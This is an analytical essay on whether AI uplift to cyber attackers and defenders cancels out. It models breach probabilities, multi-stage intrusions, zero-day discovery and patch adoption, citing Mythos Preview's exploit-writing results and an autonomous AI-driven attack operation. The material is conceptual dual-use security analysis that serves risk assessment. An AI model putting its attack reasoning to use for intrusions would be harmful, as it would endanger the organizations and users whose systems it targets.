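# Why equal AI uplift for attackers and defenders may not cancel out

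## What defensive uplift is and what it means to credit it equally

In AI assessment, uplift is the extra ability that people gain from having an AI model. A model that helps people attack computer systems or build a biological weapon often also helps the people who defend against these threats. Anyone deciding whether such a model is safe to release has to judge how far the gain to defenders makes up for the gain to attackers. Most of the evidence comes from cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders do much of the same work, and biology is the main contrasting case.

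In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model with a striking ability to find flaws in software. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes a 27-year-old bug that the model found in OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. The bug was in code that tracks which pieces of a transmission have arrived. An attacker could send a number so far outside the expected range that the code treated it as both too low and too high, and the system then wrote to an invalid address and crashed. Any OpenBSD machine that responded over the internet's standard transmission protocol could be crashed this way. The search took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings.

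OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the bug. Someone else with the same model and the same $20,000 could have kept it secret and exploited it as a zero-day, a flaw that an attacker knows about and the defender has not yet found or fixed. Anthropic did not train the model specifically for attack or defense. Carlini and colleagues write that general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy made it better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. Given a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, Anthropic's previous model produced working exploits (programs that use a flaw to attack) twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

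### Measured uplift and the claim of symmetry

Offensive uplift is the increase in what attackers can do with an AI model compared with what they can do without it. Defensive uplift is the same increase for defenders. Both definitions depend on a comparison that is easy to overlook. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's description of how to make this comparison, which is to run a controlled trial with one group that has the model and one that doesn't. The developer's danger threshold is "material uplift", and the evaluation criticizes the developer for never saying how much uplift is material.

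Measured uplift is the uplift found in a test or study, before anyone has to deploy the result. Many scores look like measured uplift but don't quite measure it. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) put Claude Sonnet 4 on both sides of a series of hacking contests. The defending agents patched 54.3% of vulnerabilities, while the attacking agents gained initial access in 28.3% of cases. This compares one agent with another, so it is weak evidence of how much either side gained from having the model. The defenders' apparent lead was also fragile, because the pattern changed once a successful defense had to keep the service running and eventually stop the attack completely.

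Realized defensive uplift is the harm averted after accounting for access, adoption, installation and attackers' responses. It is what an assessor ought to care about, but it is much harder to observe.

Symmetric crediting is the practice of treating a unit of measured defensive uplift as canceling a unit of measured offensive uplift. Written out, it becomes a claim that could be false. Let O and D stand for a model's measured offensive and defensive uplift on a common scale, and let ΔH be the change in expected harm if the developer releases the model. As a first approximation,

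ΔH = aO − dD

where a is the harm that each unit of measured offensive uplift adds in the world, and d is the harm that each unit of measured defensive uplift removes. Symmetric crediting is the claim that a = d. It predicts that a model with equal measured uplift on both sides leaves expected harm where it was. The claim can fail in either direction. If a exceeds d, a model that looks balanced in testing does net damage. If d exceeds a, an assessor who nets one for one is being too strict. (The formula is a simplification, since a and d may themselves change as both sides grow stronger, which is what contest models of attack and defense try to capture.)

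Measuring offensive and defensive uplift on a common scale also requires an assumption. Nobody has a natural conversion rate between exploits written and flaws patched, and the National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that there is no widely accepted framework for evaluating how well AI systems perform offensive or defensive tasks. An assessor who subtracts one score from the other has chosen a conversion rate, even if the assessment doesn't state it.

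In a survey of experts reported by Cybersecurity Dive, more than eight in ten respondents thought AI "very likely" to improve every defensive capability on the list, from finding vulnerabilities to responding to incidents. Yet 57% said that AI was helping attackers more in the near term. These answers are compatible, since respondents may think that attackers get more uplift, or that the same amount of uplift helps attackers more. Only the second view would count against crediting attackers' and defenders' uplift equally.

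### From a test score to harm averted

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) describes risk modeling as bridging the gap between a source of risk, such as a dangerous capability, and the actual harm. It does this for cyber offense. Defensive capability also has to be connected to its effect on actual harm, which takes at least five steps.

Defenders must have access to the model and adopt it, which means using it and acting on what it finds. They must then protect the possible points of attack, and the share they have protected is their coverage. Somebody must also install the fixes on the machines that need them, and the time between a fix's release and its installation is the patch latency. Finally, attackers who find one route closed may try another.

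Suppose that, if nothing were lost along the way, a unit of offensive uplift would add as much harm as a unit of defensive uplift would remove. Suppose also that 80% of the benefit survives each step. After the defender's five steps, 0.8⁵, or about 33%, of the benefit remains. An attacker with only three steps (obtain the model, learn to use it, and find a target that is still open) keeps about 51%. On these invented figures, the defensive unit averts about 64% as much harm as the offensive unit adds, so crediting them equally overstates the defense by more than half. The result depends on the percentages as much as on the number of steps. For example, a defender whose updates install automatically may lose almost nothing at that step.

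The percentages must also be shares of harm, which can differ greatly from shares of organizations. Anthropic gave about 50 partners early access to Mythos Preview, and its update on the program, *Project Glasswing* (2026), says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing the model. Mozilla is one adopter, but everyone who updates the browser benefits.

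In open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, a smaller share of the flaws found gets fixed. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models have found there. By November 2, 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidates, which are distinct crashes or suspected vulnerabilities counted before any review. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009 as real. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, 3,225 of them directly from Anthropic without that review, and had patched 629, about 12% of the flaws reported. Anthropic adds that a released patch may not have been widely installed.

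Outside assessments are less favorable. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's public ledger. The maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, examined 34 of the reports he had received and judged that 19 described no vulnerability. The two counts of fixes don't match, but both are in the hundreds, while the reports number in the thousands.

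Part of the gap comes from timing, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and part comes from labor. Anthropic wrote in May that the limit on progress had moved from finding flaws to verifying, disclosing and patching them, and that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies that used its scanning tool on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. So how much of the benefit a defender loses between finding flaws and patching them depends a good deal on who owns the code.

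Fixing a flaw on every machine may still prevent no attacks if nobody was going to use it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) relays that of roughly 95,000 vulnerabilities added to the standard public catalog this year, about 200 appear on the US government's list of those known to have been exploited. The list cannot include attacks that nobody noticed, so the true share is higher. There is still reason to fix the other flaws, because a flaw that one party can find easily will probably not stay hidden from others. The developers of OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote machines, have seen several cases in which a different researcher independently discovered a bug that AI tools had already found.

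*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) comes closest to estimating realized defensive uplift. It compares firms that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian technology firms that did not. The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures of vulnerabilities and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, but this was because disclosures grew while the number of exploited flaws did not change. Mosk concludes that defenders found and fixed more flaws before attackers exploited them, which is plausible. But realized uplift depends on how many of the extra flaws attackers would ever have used, which is a separate question.

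An attacker can turn a higher score into results without having to persuade a maintainer or update other people's machines. The National Academies observe that AI compresses reconnaissance, vulnerability discovery and social engineering into fewer steps and less time, whereas validating alerts, coordinating responses and deploying patches require several teams and considerable care. Defenders' work can also give attackers a starting point, because a published patch reveals where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding that the model turns newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours, which used to take weeks. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that by November Google had found at least one hostile operation that did this with no human involved. The time to exploit, measured from a flaw's disclosure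 to its first confirmed use in an attack, could shrink considerably.

The attacker's path is often shorter, but not always, since a working exploit only gives the attacker a way in. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists nine arguments that defenders have the advantage and nine that attackers do. The arguments for defenders include that attacks take time and that an attacker must penetrate all the defenses.

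### The offense-defense balance

Scholars of war studied a similar question long before AI. The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of carrying out and defending against a given kind of attack, and the idea goes back to a 1978 article by the political scientist Robert Jervis. *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (Fearon, 1997) summarizes the theory as saying that whatever makes offensive operations cheaper and more effective tends to make competition between states fiercer. *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) answered critics who thought the idea too vague to use. It defined the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed, so a high ratio favors defense. Military planners have a rule of thumb that an invader needs three times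 the defender's numbers, whereas in cybersecurity, Lohn notes, the common belief is that attackers have the advantage, though there is no consensus.

The definition does not apply well to computer networks, which have no territory to take. Lohn finds writers on cybersecurity using "the balance" for the stability of relations between rivals, money spent, the extent of damage, one side's power to coerce the other, and difficulty or inconvenience. Even the money spent is hard to estimate, since published cost estimates for offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude. Lohn concludes that defining a single balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that the useful question is how AI changes the current situation. One model could therefore make attacks both cheaper and less damaging, which would favor offense in one sense and defense in another. Symmetric crediting is a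 claim about expected harm, so evidence about cost or difficulty bears on it only through a further argument that connects them to harm.

### Why defense deserves some credit

None of this is a reason to set d at zero. An assessor who ignored defensive uplift would have to regard every useful security tool as purely harmful, because nearly anything that reveals a weakness reveals it to both sides. Carlini and colleagues give the example of fuzzers, programs that feed software random input and watch for crashes. When fuzzers first became widely used, people worried that they would help attackers find vulnerabilities faster, and they did. Fuzzers are now a standard part of defense, and one large project runs them continuously on important open-source software. Counting only the harm would have led an assessor to oppose fuzzers, and to leave the OpenBSD bug in place for the next person who found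 it.

Carlini and colleagues go further and predict that language models will eventually benefit defenders more than attackers, though they allow that attackers may gain more in the short term if developers release models carelessly. They work for the company that built Mythos Preview, and the history of fuzzers only partly supports their prediction. A fuzzer finds a crash but a person still has to write the exploit, whereas Mythos Preview can also write the exploit, so the history of fuzzers is good evidence that defensive uplift deserves some credit but weak evidence that it deserves full credit.

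How much credit defensive uplift deserves is unsettled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether attackers or defenders benefit more, and says the outcome depends partly on choices about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) argues that attackers gain disproportionately, for reasons including the consequences of failure, the slow deployment of remedies and defenders' greater need for reliability.

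One argument against symmetric crediting is that an attacker may need only one success, while a defender must protect many points. Fixes may also arrive after the attack, and attackers may adopt new tools sooner. Many organizations are below the security poverty line, meaning they lack the money, staff and influence to secure themselves adequately. Protecting some targets may lead to displacement, the movement of attacks to less protected ones. Some harms, above all in biology, cannot be undone. However, AI may also give defenders lasting advantages, and there may be offensive-then-defensive scaling, in which growing investment by both sides first helps the attacker and later the defender. A netting rule, which combines offensive and defensive uplift into one judgment about releasing a model, requires assumptions about all of these points.

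## One successful attack against many defended points

The most familiar argument against assuming that equal uplift cancels out is that an attacker needs only one success, while a defender has to stop every attempt. Security professionals call this the defender's dilemma. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report on AI and cyber conflict from the think tank CNAS, counts it among attackers' historical structural advantages. The dilemma explains well why networks are hard to defend, but it doesn't by itself show that attackers gain an advantage when a new tool helps both sides equally.

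### The chance of at least one breach

Suppose an attacker makes n attempts, each with probability p of success, and no attempt affects the others. The defender stops any one attempt with probability 1 − p and stops all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So the chance of at least one breach is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1% and n is 100, P is about 63%, so a defender with a 99% chance of stopping each attack will probably still suffer a breach. To keep the chance of a breach down to 5%, the defender must hold p to about 1 in 2,000 against 100 attempts, and to about 1 in 200,000 against 10,000 attempts.

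Now suppose AI lets the attacker make twice as many attempts and lets the defender halve the success rate of each. With n = 200 and p = 0.5%, the chance of a breach is 63.3%, compared with 63.4% before. When p is small, P is very close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends almost entirely on np, the expected number of successful attacks, which is 1 in both cases. The attacker's need for only one success makes the risk high to begin with, but doesn't make it grow when both sides improve by the same factor.

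Halving p barely lowers the chance of a breach when that chance is already very high. With 1,000 attempts at p = 1%, for example, it only falls from nearly 100% to 99.3%. If one breach does all the possible damage, as when a thief copies a secret design, the defender's improvement is almost worthless. Doubling the number of attempts would also gain the attacker almost nothing, because a breach is already nearly certain. If every breach does its own damage, as when criminals extort one company after another, expected harm is proportional to np, so halving p still halves it.

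### When better defense does not halve p

The argument therefore needs a further premise, which is that doubling measured defensive capability does not halve p. This is often true.

One reason is incomplete coverage. Imagine that an attacker tries points at random and gets in wherever there is no protection, so that p is proportional to the unprotected share. A defender who doubles coverage from 10% to 20% reduces the unprotected share from 90% to 80%, which lowers p by only 11%. Doubling coverage from 45% to 90% lowers p by 82%. The dividing line is a starting coverage of one third, where doubling exactly halves what is left. On this simple model, the premise holds for defenders who have protected less than a third of their points and fails for those who have protected more. (In practice it also matters how far the flaws that defenders fix are the ones attackers would have found.)

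Many defenders may be on the wrong side of that line. CNAS notes that the most powerful AI capabilities increasingly require a lot of computation to run. Defenders may be unable to afford them for everything they have to protect, while an attacker can still pay to search one part of it. *Core Collapse* (2026), a paper from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, argues that most organizations add systems faster than they add security resources, so their "coverage density" (defensive resources divided by the number of things to defend) falls over time. The paper relies on its author's consulting experience and gives no measurements, but if it is right, a defender's tools can improve while its coverage gets worse.

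AI may also strengthen a defense that attackers can bypass. The Cloud Security Alliance imagines a company with valuable data in a cloud database. An attacker who goes straight for the database must get past three strong defenses, and the chance of doing so is less than one in a billion. An attacker who instead sends a deceptive email to a developer, takes over the developer's computer and uses the passwords stored there has a chance of 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.9, or 0.045%. With these invented figures, a tool that made the database a thousand times harder to attack would leave the company's risk almost unchanged, even though a test of database security would show enormous defensive uplift. The example also shows how a modest improvement can help defenders, because email filtering that let through half as many deceptive messages would halve the company's risk.

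Attackers can also tolerate worse tools. In *How Agentic AI Reshapes Security Economics*, an article for the software company Splunk, the security researcher David Bianco writes that an attacker can succeed with AI that fails 95% of the time, because another attempt costs almost nothing. A defender whose tool is wrong 5% of the time gets too many false alarms or misses real attacks. At a 5% success rate, 14 independent attempts give the attacker a better than even chance of succeeding at least once, and 45 give a 90% chance. An unreliable model can therefore raise n well before it does much to lower p. This is a good reason to expect an early advantage for attackers, but it should weaken as models become more reliable.

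### Attacks with several stages

The attempts described so far are single events that work or don't, but many serious intrusions take several steps. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, 2020), which the defense company Lockheed Martin first issued in 2011, divides an intrusion into seven stages. The intruder studies the target, builds a malicious file, delivers it, triggers the flaw it exploits, installs a way back in and opens a channel for remote control. Only in the seventh stage can the intruder steal or damage anything. Blocking any one stage stops the intrusion, and the paper concludes that such intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

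Lohn argues that attackers must penetrate all defenses. A mistake at any point can end the attack, since an intruder may have to communicate with a machine without triggering the firewall, install software without triggering the antivirus program, and then move data without triggering the network monitoring.

If an intruder must pass k stages, and passes each one undetected with probability q, then

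p = qᵏ

With five stages and q = 0.5, an attempt succeeds 3.1% of the time. If the defender lowers q to 0.4, the success rate falls to 1.0%. Reducing q by one fifth at each stage therefore removes two thirds of the successful attacks, enough to cancel a tripling of the number of attempts. This is the strongest reply to the one-success argument, because p can fall by much more than the measured improvement.

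But the exponent magnifies attackers' improvements too. If AI helps the intruder and q rises to 0.6, an attempt succeeds 7.8% of the time, two and a half times as often as before. Having many stages is therefore no reason to credit defense more heavily in general. Measuring the two effects separately can also mislead. The attacker's gain adds 4.7 percentage points to p and the defender's removes 2.1, so subtracting one from the other suggests a net gain for the attacker of more than two points. Yet if both changes happen together and offset each other, q stays at 0.5 and p is unchanged.

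Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) also multiply stage probabilities in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, but they ask their experts how likely an attacker is to pass a stage given success at the one before. The q in the formula needs to be defined with the same care, because success at one stage often makes the next easier. For example, an administrator's stolen password may open several stages at once. If it gets an intruder through all five, there is effectively only one stage, and the chance of success is 50% instead of 3%. Some attacks have only one stage to begin with. Lohn's example is Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read other people's private information directly from the servers of ordinary websites. Those servers existed to give users access to their own data, so there were few other defenses in the way.

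Most organizations have many routes in and several layers of defense along each. Cloud Security Alliance gives the chance that at least one route works as 1 − (1 − bᵏ)ᵐ, where m is the number of routes, k is the number of layers on each, and b is the probability that an attacker gets past a layer. With three layers and b = 10%, the attacker has a 0.1% chance of success on a single route and a 9.5% chance across 100 routes. Adding a fourth layer to every route would reduce the 9.5% to 1%, and the attacker would need ten times as many routes to bring it back up.

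The benefit depends on adding the layers to every route. If one of the original 100 routes has a single layer instead of three, the attacker's overall chance nearly doubles, to 18.5%. Layers are also expensive. *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the stage-by-stage approach, says the approach is very hard to put into practice and suits large organizations with plenty of money and intelligence staff. Zeltser, in *Transform the Defender's Dilemma into the Defender's Advantage*, recommends a cheaper version, which is to send all logins to outside software through a single sign-on service, where the defender can require a second form of identification and watch for odd behavior. That adds a layer to many routes at once, but it also gives attackers one very valuable target.

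### The intruder's dilemma and the attacker's dilemma

The idea that intruders have a dilemma of their own goes back at least to the blog post *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma* (Bejtlich, 2009). Bejtlich wrote that although an intruder needs to exploit only one victim to compromise an organization, a defender needs to detect only one sign of the intruder to start responding.

The second statement uses the same mathematics as the first, with the roles reversed. If an intrusion leaves 20 traces and the defender has a 5% chance of noticing each one, the chance of noticing at least one is 64%. An intruder who spreads to more machines leaves more traces and so is more likely to be noticed. Bejtlich adds that this depends on how much the defender can see, which the security team often can't control because it doesn't own the computers.

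Bianco (2021), in *Five Lies and a Truth*, expanded the point into what he calls the attacker's dilemma, in which attackers have to get everything right throughout an attack while defenders need to detect them only once. He objects that the defender's dilemma considers only the initial point of entry. An intruder may get in with a previously unseen exploit, but defenders can still recognize what the intruder does next.

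Stated that way, the attacker's dilemma is as one-sided as the slogan it replaces, because detecting an intruder only starts a response, as Bejtlich noted, and the response can fail or come too late. Bianco accepts much of this in his later article. He writes that AI agents can complete in minutes an attack that used to take days or weeks, so defenders still have a chance to catch them at every stage but far less time to do it. In the formula, q therefore has to include the chance that the defender notices the intruder but cannot act in time. This means greater speed can raise q even if the attacker is no better at hiding.

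Defenders can regain some of that time. Lohn suggests delaying dangerous actions, such as encrypting a disk or transferring large files, until a person approves them. This reduces productivity somewhat, which a business may not accept.

### Which attacks fit which picture

The idea that an attacker needs only one success fits smash-and-grab attacks best. TaoSecurity's *Incident Detection Paradigms* (2009), another post on Bejtlich's blog, concedes that intruders become harder to detect as they stay for less time and take less data, but says both are good for the defense. That is fair if the intruder wanted to read a company's email for a year, but it helps the defender little if the intruder wanted one file and needed ten minutes to get it.

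Long intrusions into a particular organization fit the picture of an attack as a series of stages much better. Spies who want to stay in a network have to keep avoiding detection, and Lohn points out that they may need to break in many times if defenders keep finding and expelling them. Deadlines also help defenders. If an attack is useful only during a crisis, a few defensive successes may delay the attacker until the crisis is over.

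It also matters whether the attacker needs one particular target or will accept any. The first formula assumes attempts are independent, but repeated attempts on the same target often aren't. Suppose one organization in 100 has a flaw that lets a certain attack through, and the rest are immune. Running that attack 100 times against one organization picked at random gives a 1% chance of success, because if it fails once it will always fail. Running it once against each of 100 organizations picked at random gives a 63% chance of at least one success. Lohn's example is an attacker who only wants to create havoc in a town and can attack the police station, the dam, the electric grid and the fire department at the same time. Such an attacker benefits fully from a larger n and can also look for the weakest victim. An attacker who needs a particular reactor's control system benefits much less, unless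 the extra attempts differ from one another.

### What failed attempts cost, and how AI changes n

Failed attacks can also make later ones less likely to succeed. Lohn writes that an individual failure does attackers little harm unless it reveals their techniques or infrastructure. Hutchins and colleagues show how a failure can reveal them, using three attempts from one campaign over seven months. In December the defenders blocked the delivery of a malicious file and found that it contained a zero-day exploit. In March the attackers reused the exploit but changed how they packaged and delivered it. The earlier defenses missed it, but another defense stopped the attempt. By June the defenders had protection at every stage from packaging to remote control.

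Even a little learning of this kind makes a large difference. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and each failure makes the next attempt 10% less likely to succeed than the one before. Then 100 attempts give the attacker about a 9.5% chance of succeeding at least once, instead of the 63% they would have if every attempt had a 1% chance. A thousand more attempts would add almost nothing.

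Human attackers also had to be sparing because their resources were limited. Guido (2014), in *C2*, a post to a security mailing list, rejected the defender's dilemma on these grounds, arguing that attackers cannot invest equally in every opportunity. This objection was good in 2014 but is weaker now that attackers can hand the work to AI. Bianco estimates that setting up an AI-run attack takes between an afternoon and a few days and costs hundreds of dollars at most. The Cloud Security Alliance adds that AI lets less skilled people run competent campaigns, so every defender faces more attackers as well as more attempts. The new attackers may be the bigger problem, since what a defender has learned about one group's tools may be useless against another's.

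How much this helps attackers depends on how easily they can replace what they lose. Bianco thinks exposure is still permanent, because once defenders detect a tool, they can identify it, share the details and block it everywhere. But if AI can produce a new tool as easily as a new attempt, defenders learn very little from each failure. The 10% penalty in the example then shrinks toward zero, and the attacker's chance of success rises back toward 63%.

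Defenders can limit n directly, for example by locking an account after too many wrong passwords. They can also use decoys to make repeated attempts risky for the attacker. The Cloud Security Alliance calculates that if 20% of the apparent targets on a network are decoys, an attacker choosing at random needs an average of only 1.25 tries to reach a real one, so the decoys barely slow the attack. But if touching a decoy alerts the defenders, an agent that explores ten machines has an 89% chance of setting off an alarm. Bianco expects AI agents to fall for decoys that a human would distrust, and to leave more evidence because they do more, but he doesn't report a test of either claim. If he is right, the cheapest way to increase n is also one of the easiest to detect, at least for defenders who can respond automatically.

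It is hard to estimate how far AI will increase n. Murray and colleagues model nine kinds of attack, calculating expected damage from the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per success. They distinguish "volume uplift" (more attacks) from "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance that each attack works). In their results, which they describe as illustrative, all four factors contribute and neither kind of uplift dominates. When nine cybersecurity experts estimated AI's effect on ransomware attacks against smaller companies, they disagreed far more about quantities, including the numbers of attackers and attempts, than about probabilities of success. Some of this difference arises because probabilities cannot exceed 1, while the number of attempts has no upper limit. Even so, the estimate of n remains poor, and without a better one an assessor cannot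 tell how far p would have to fall to keep the number of breaches from rising.

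## What happens when both sides get the same boost

Attackers and defenders who look for flaws in the same software are doing the same job, so AI might multiply both sides' results by the same factor. In the model from Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), an equal boost helps the attacker while both sides are finding few flaws, and helps the defender once both are finding many. They call this offensive-then-defensive scaling.

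### The zero-day model

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, which economists use to study competition and conflict. It takes the attacker's investment A and the defender's investment D, and gives the success S that the attacker can expect:

E[S] = F(A, D)

Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that treating the offense-defense balance as a single ratio of spending assumes that the ratio is the same at every level of spending. If $3 million is just enough to beat a defender's $1 million, then $6 million must be just enough to beat $2 million, which may be false. One of their measures, success-from-a-ratio, holds the ratio of investments fixed and tracks how well the attacker does as both sides invest more. This measure suits the case where both sides are credited with the same AI uplift, because multiplying both investments by the same factor changes their level but not their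 ratio.

They apply this to zero-days. Suppose a system contains N flaws, and one unit of effort yields one discovery on average. An attacker who spends A units finds A flaws, or all N if A is larger. The defender finds D, and so misses a share (N − D)/N. If the two searches are unrelated, the defender has missed that same share of the attacker's flaws, and the attacker's expected number of zero-days is

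E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

With ten flaws and two units of effort on each side, the attacker gets 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 zero-days. If both sides double their effort to four units, the attacker gets 4 × 0.6 = 2.4. If both double again to eight, the attacker gets 1.6 again, and at ten units each, the defender finds every flaw and the attacker gets none. The attacker gets the most zero-days, 2.5, when each side finds half the flaws.

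When both sides have found only a small share of the flaws, they have mostly found different ones, so extra searching gives the attacker more flaws that the defender doesn't know about. Later, the defender has found so many of the flaws that it already knows about most of the new ones the attacker finds.

Garfinkel and Dafoe show this pattern in graphs, and a little further algebra on their formula turns it into a rule. Let c = D/N be the defender's starting coverage, meaning here the share of flaws the defender has found. Before the boost, the attacker has A(1 − c) zero-days. Multiplying both efforts by g changes this to gA(1 − gc), as long as neither side has run out of flaws to find. The boost helps the defender only if

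g(1 − gc) < 1 − c

Rearranging gives g − 1 < c(g² − 1), and dividing by g − 1 gives

c > 1/(g + 1)

For a doubling, the dividing line is again one third. The condition no longer depends on the attacker's effort, so the line is the same for a small criminal group and an intelligence service. The table gives the attacker's number of zero-days after the boost as a multiple of the number before it.

| Starting coverage | Both sides × 2 | Both sides × 4 | Both sides × 10 |
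|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.98 | 3.88 | 9.09 |
| 10% | 1.78 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |

The same measured uplift on both sides can therefore multiply an attacker's zero-days by nine or eliminate them. Symmetric crediting is right only when coverage equals 1/(g + 1), as it does in the table at 20% with a fourfold boost. The table also shows that a large boost can help a defender whom a small one would hurt. But a defender with 10% coverage who gets a tenfold boost in several steps first goes through the smaller boosts that hurt.

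### Four conditions that produce the pattern

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion. The defender spreads its army evenly along a border with ten crossing points, while the attacker concentrates its forces at a few of them and needs twice the defender's strength to break through. Let one unit be the largest force that fits at one point. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit of the attacker's force gets through. With two units each, 1.2 get through, but with four each, only 0.8 does. With five each, nothing gets through, even though the defender has only half a unit at each point.

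Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough for offensive-then-defensive scaling, though they aren't strictly necessary. Local defense superiority means an attack achieves almost nothing at any point where the defender has full protection. Defensive saturation means the defender can fully protect every point with enough investment. Gap exploitation means that at some lower level of investment, the attacker will probably find a point where its own effort far exceeds the defender's. Aggregative success means the attack as a whole achieves something if it succeeds at any point and fails otherwise.

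Defensive saturation is the condition most likely to fail. Suppose a warship fires interceptors at incoming missiles, and each interceptor has a probability P of hitting its target. If Q is the chance that a surviving missile hits the ship, the expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

where A is now the number of missiles and D the number of interceptors. Doubling both leaves D/A unchanged and doubles the hits. Two interceptors per missile, each with a 70% chance of success, let 9% of the missiles through whether there are ten or a thousand. To escape this, the ship would need something like a solid wall of interceptors, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that is possible, since the interceptors would get in one another's way. More investment on both sides then favors the attacker at every level.

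The model also describes each side doing more of what it already does. Garfinkel and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019) distinguishes this kind of change from new forms of force, whose effects are much harder to predict. Before the First World War, for example, most analysts failed to see how much machine guns and barbed wire favored defense. So far AI seems to fit the first, more predictable kind of change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that AI has mainly accelerated or scaled existing kinds of cyberattack and has not created new ones.

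### Plugging holes, watching holes and spotting forgeries

The zero-day model assumes that defenders fix the vulnerabilities they find, but some can't. For instance, a hospital may depend on a scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business, and be able to do little about a known flaw except monitor the machine's connections.

Suppose there are ten holes and the defender has enough staff to watch three. When both sides find two holes, the attacker has 1.6 unwatched ones on average, as before. When both find four, the attacker has 2.8, and when both find eight, it has 5.6. Every shared improvement in searching now helps the attacker, because the defender can't watch more than three holes. If AI can also do the watching, that limit rises and the defender's position becomes more like that of a defender who can plug holes.

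Bono (2026), in *The Adversarial Discount*, models defenses whose effectiveness depends on the attacker's AI. In his model this AI strengthens attacks and also wears down defenses that are already in place, for example by learning to evade a detector. The odds of a breach are

q/(1 − q) = [q₀/(1 − q₀)] × h/(1 + e)

where q₀ is the chance of a breach without AI, h is the factor by which AI strengthens the attack, and e is the effective strength of the AI defense. Suppose q₀ is 20%. A defense with e = 1 lowers the chance of a breach to about 11%, and an attacker whose AI doubles h raises it back to 20%. If the attacker's AI also halves e, the chance becomes 25%, which is worse than if neither side had AI. A test of the defense against attackers without AI would miss this loss of effectiveness.

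Bono also finds that sharing warnings can offset the attacker's advantage of having many places to attack. If a warning in one place fully informs detection everywhere else, the relative effectiveness of attack and defense doesn't depend on the number of places. In his benchmark case without sharing, protection at each place shrinks toward zero as the number of places grows. These results are mathematical, not empirical, but they suggest how a defender who can only watch might come closer to saturation.

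When AI improves both the making of deceptive items and the checking of them, the outcome depends on whether examining an item can reveal the deception. If it can, better checking should win in the end. A software flaw is part of the program, so a perfect checker would find it however well somebody had hidden it. If the deception is about where the item came from, the forger may win. A forger with access to the same checker can keep revising until the forgery passes, and a perfect imitation of an email from the finance director contains nothing to detect. The defender then needs outside evidence, such as a phone call or a cryptographic signature. Results about finding software flaws therefore may not carry over to phishing, even when the same AI model helps with both.

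### Whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that the two searches are unrelated. Lohn gives an example that shows how much this assumption matters. A defending agent finds and fixes a million weaknesses, and a weaker attacking agent finds a thousand. If both draw at random from the same pool, the attacker succeeds if it finds even one weakness that the defender missed. In a pool of two million, the defender would have missed about 500 of the attacker's thousand. To have even a 50% chance of closing all thousand, the defender would need to have fixed more than 99.9% of the pool, missing only about 700 weaknesses.

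In Lohn's alternative, the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one finds, and more. If the defender has the stronger agent, the attacker has nothing to exploit, even if the defender has missed another million weaknesses. An attacker would need an agent at least as capable as the defender's to find any of those.

The outcome therefore depends on the share of the attacker's flaws that the defender has also found, which may be very different from the defender's share of all flaws. If the attacker has found A flaws and the defender has also found a share r of them, the attacker has A(1 − r) zero-days. When a boost multiplies the attacker's finds by g, the number of zero-days falls only if the missed share, 1 − r, drops to less than 1/g of its old value. Suppose a defender has found only 20% of all flaws but half of those the attacker has found, because both sides find the easy ones first.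 If the boost doubles the attacker's finds, the overlap must rise from 50% to more than 75% for the defender to benefit.

Rescorla argued in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, as Garfinkel and Dafoe summarize it, that an attacker is unlikely to rediscover any particular flaw that a defender finds, so defenders' searches do little to reduce the supply of zero-days. Boosting both sides would then strongly favor the attacker. To support his argument, Rescorla examined whether software runs out of flaws as people find them, and he could not rule out from the data a constant rate of discovery over long periods.

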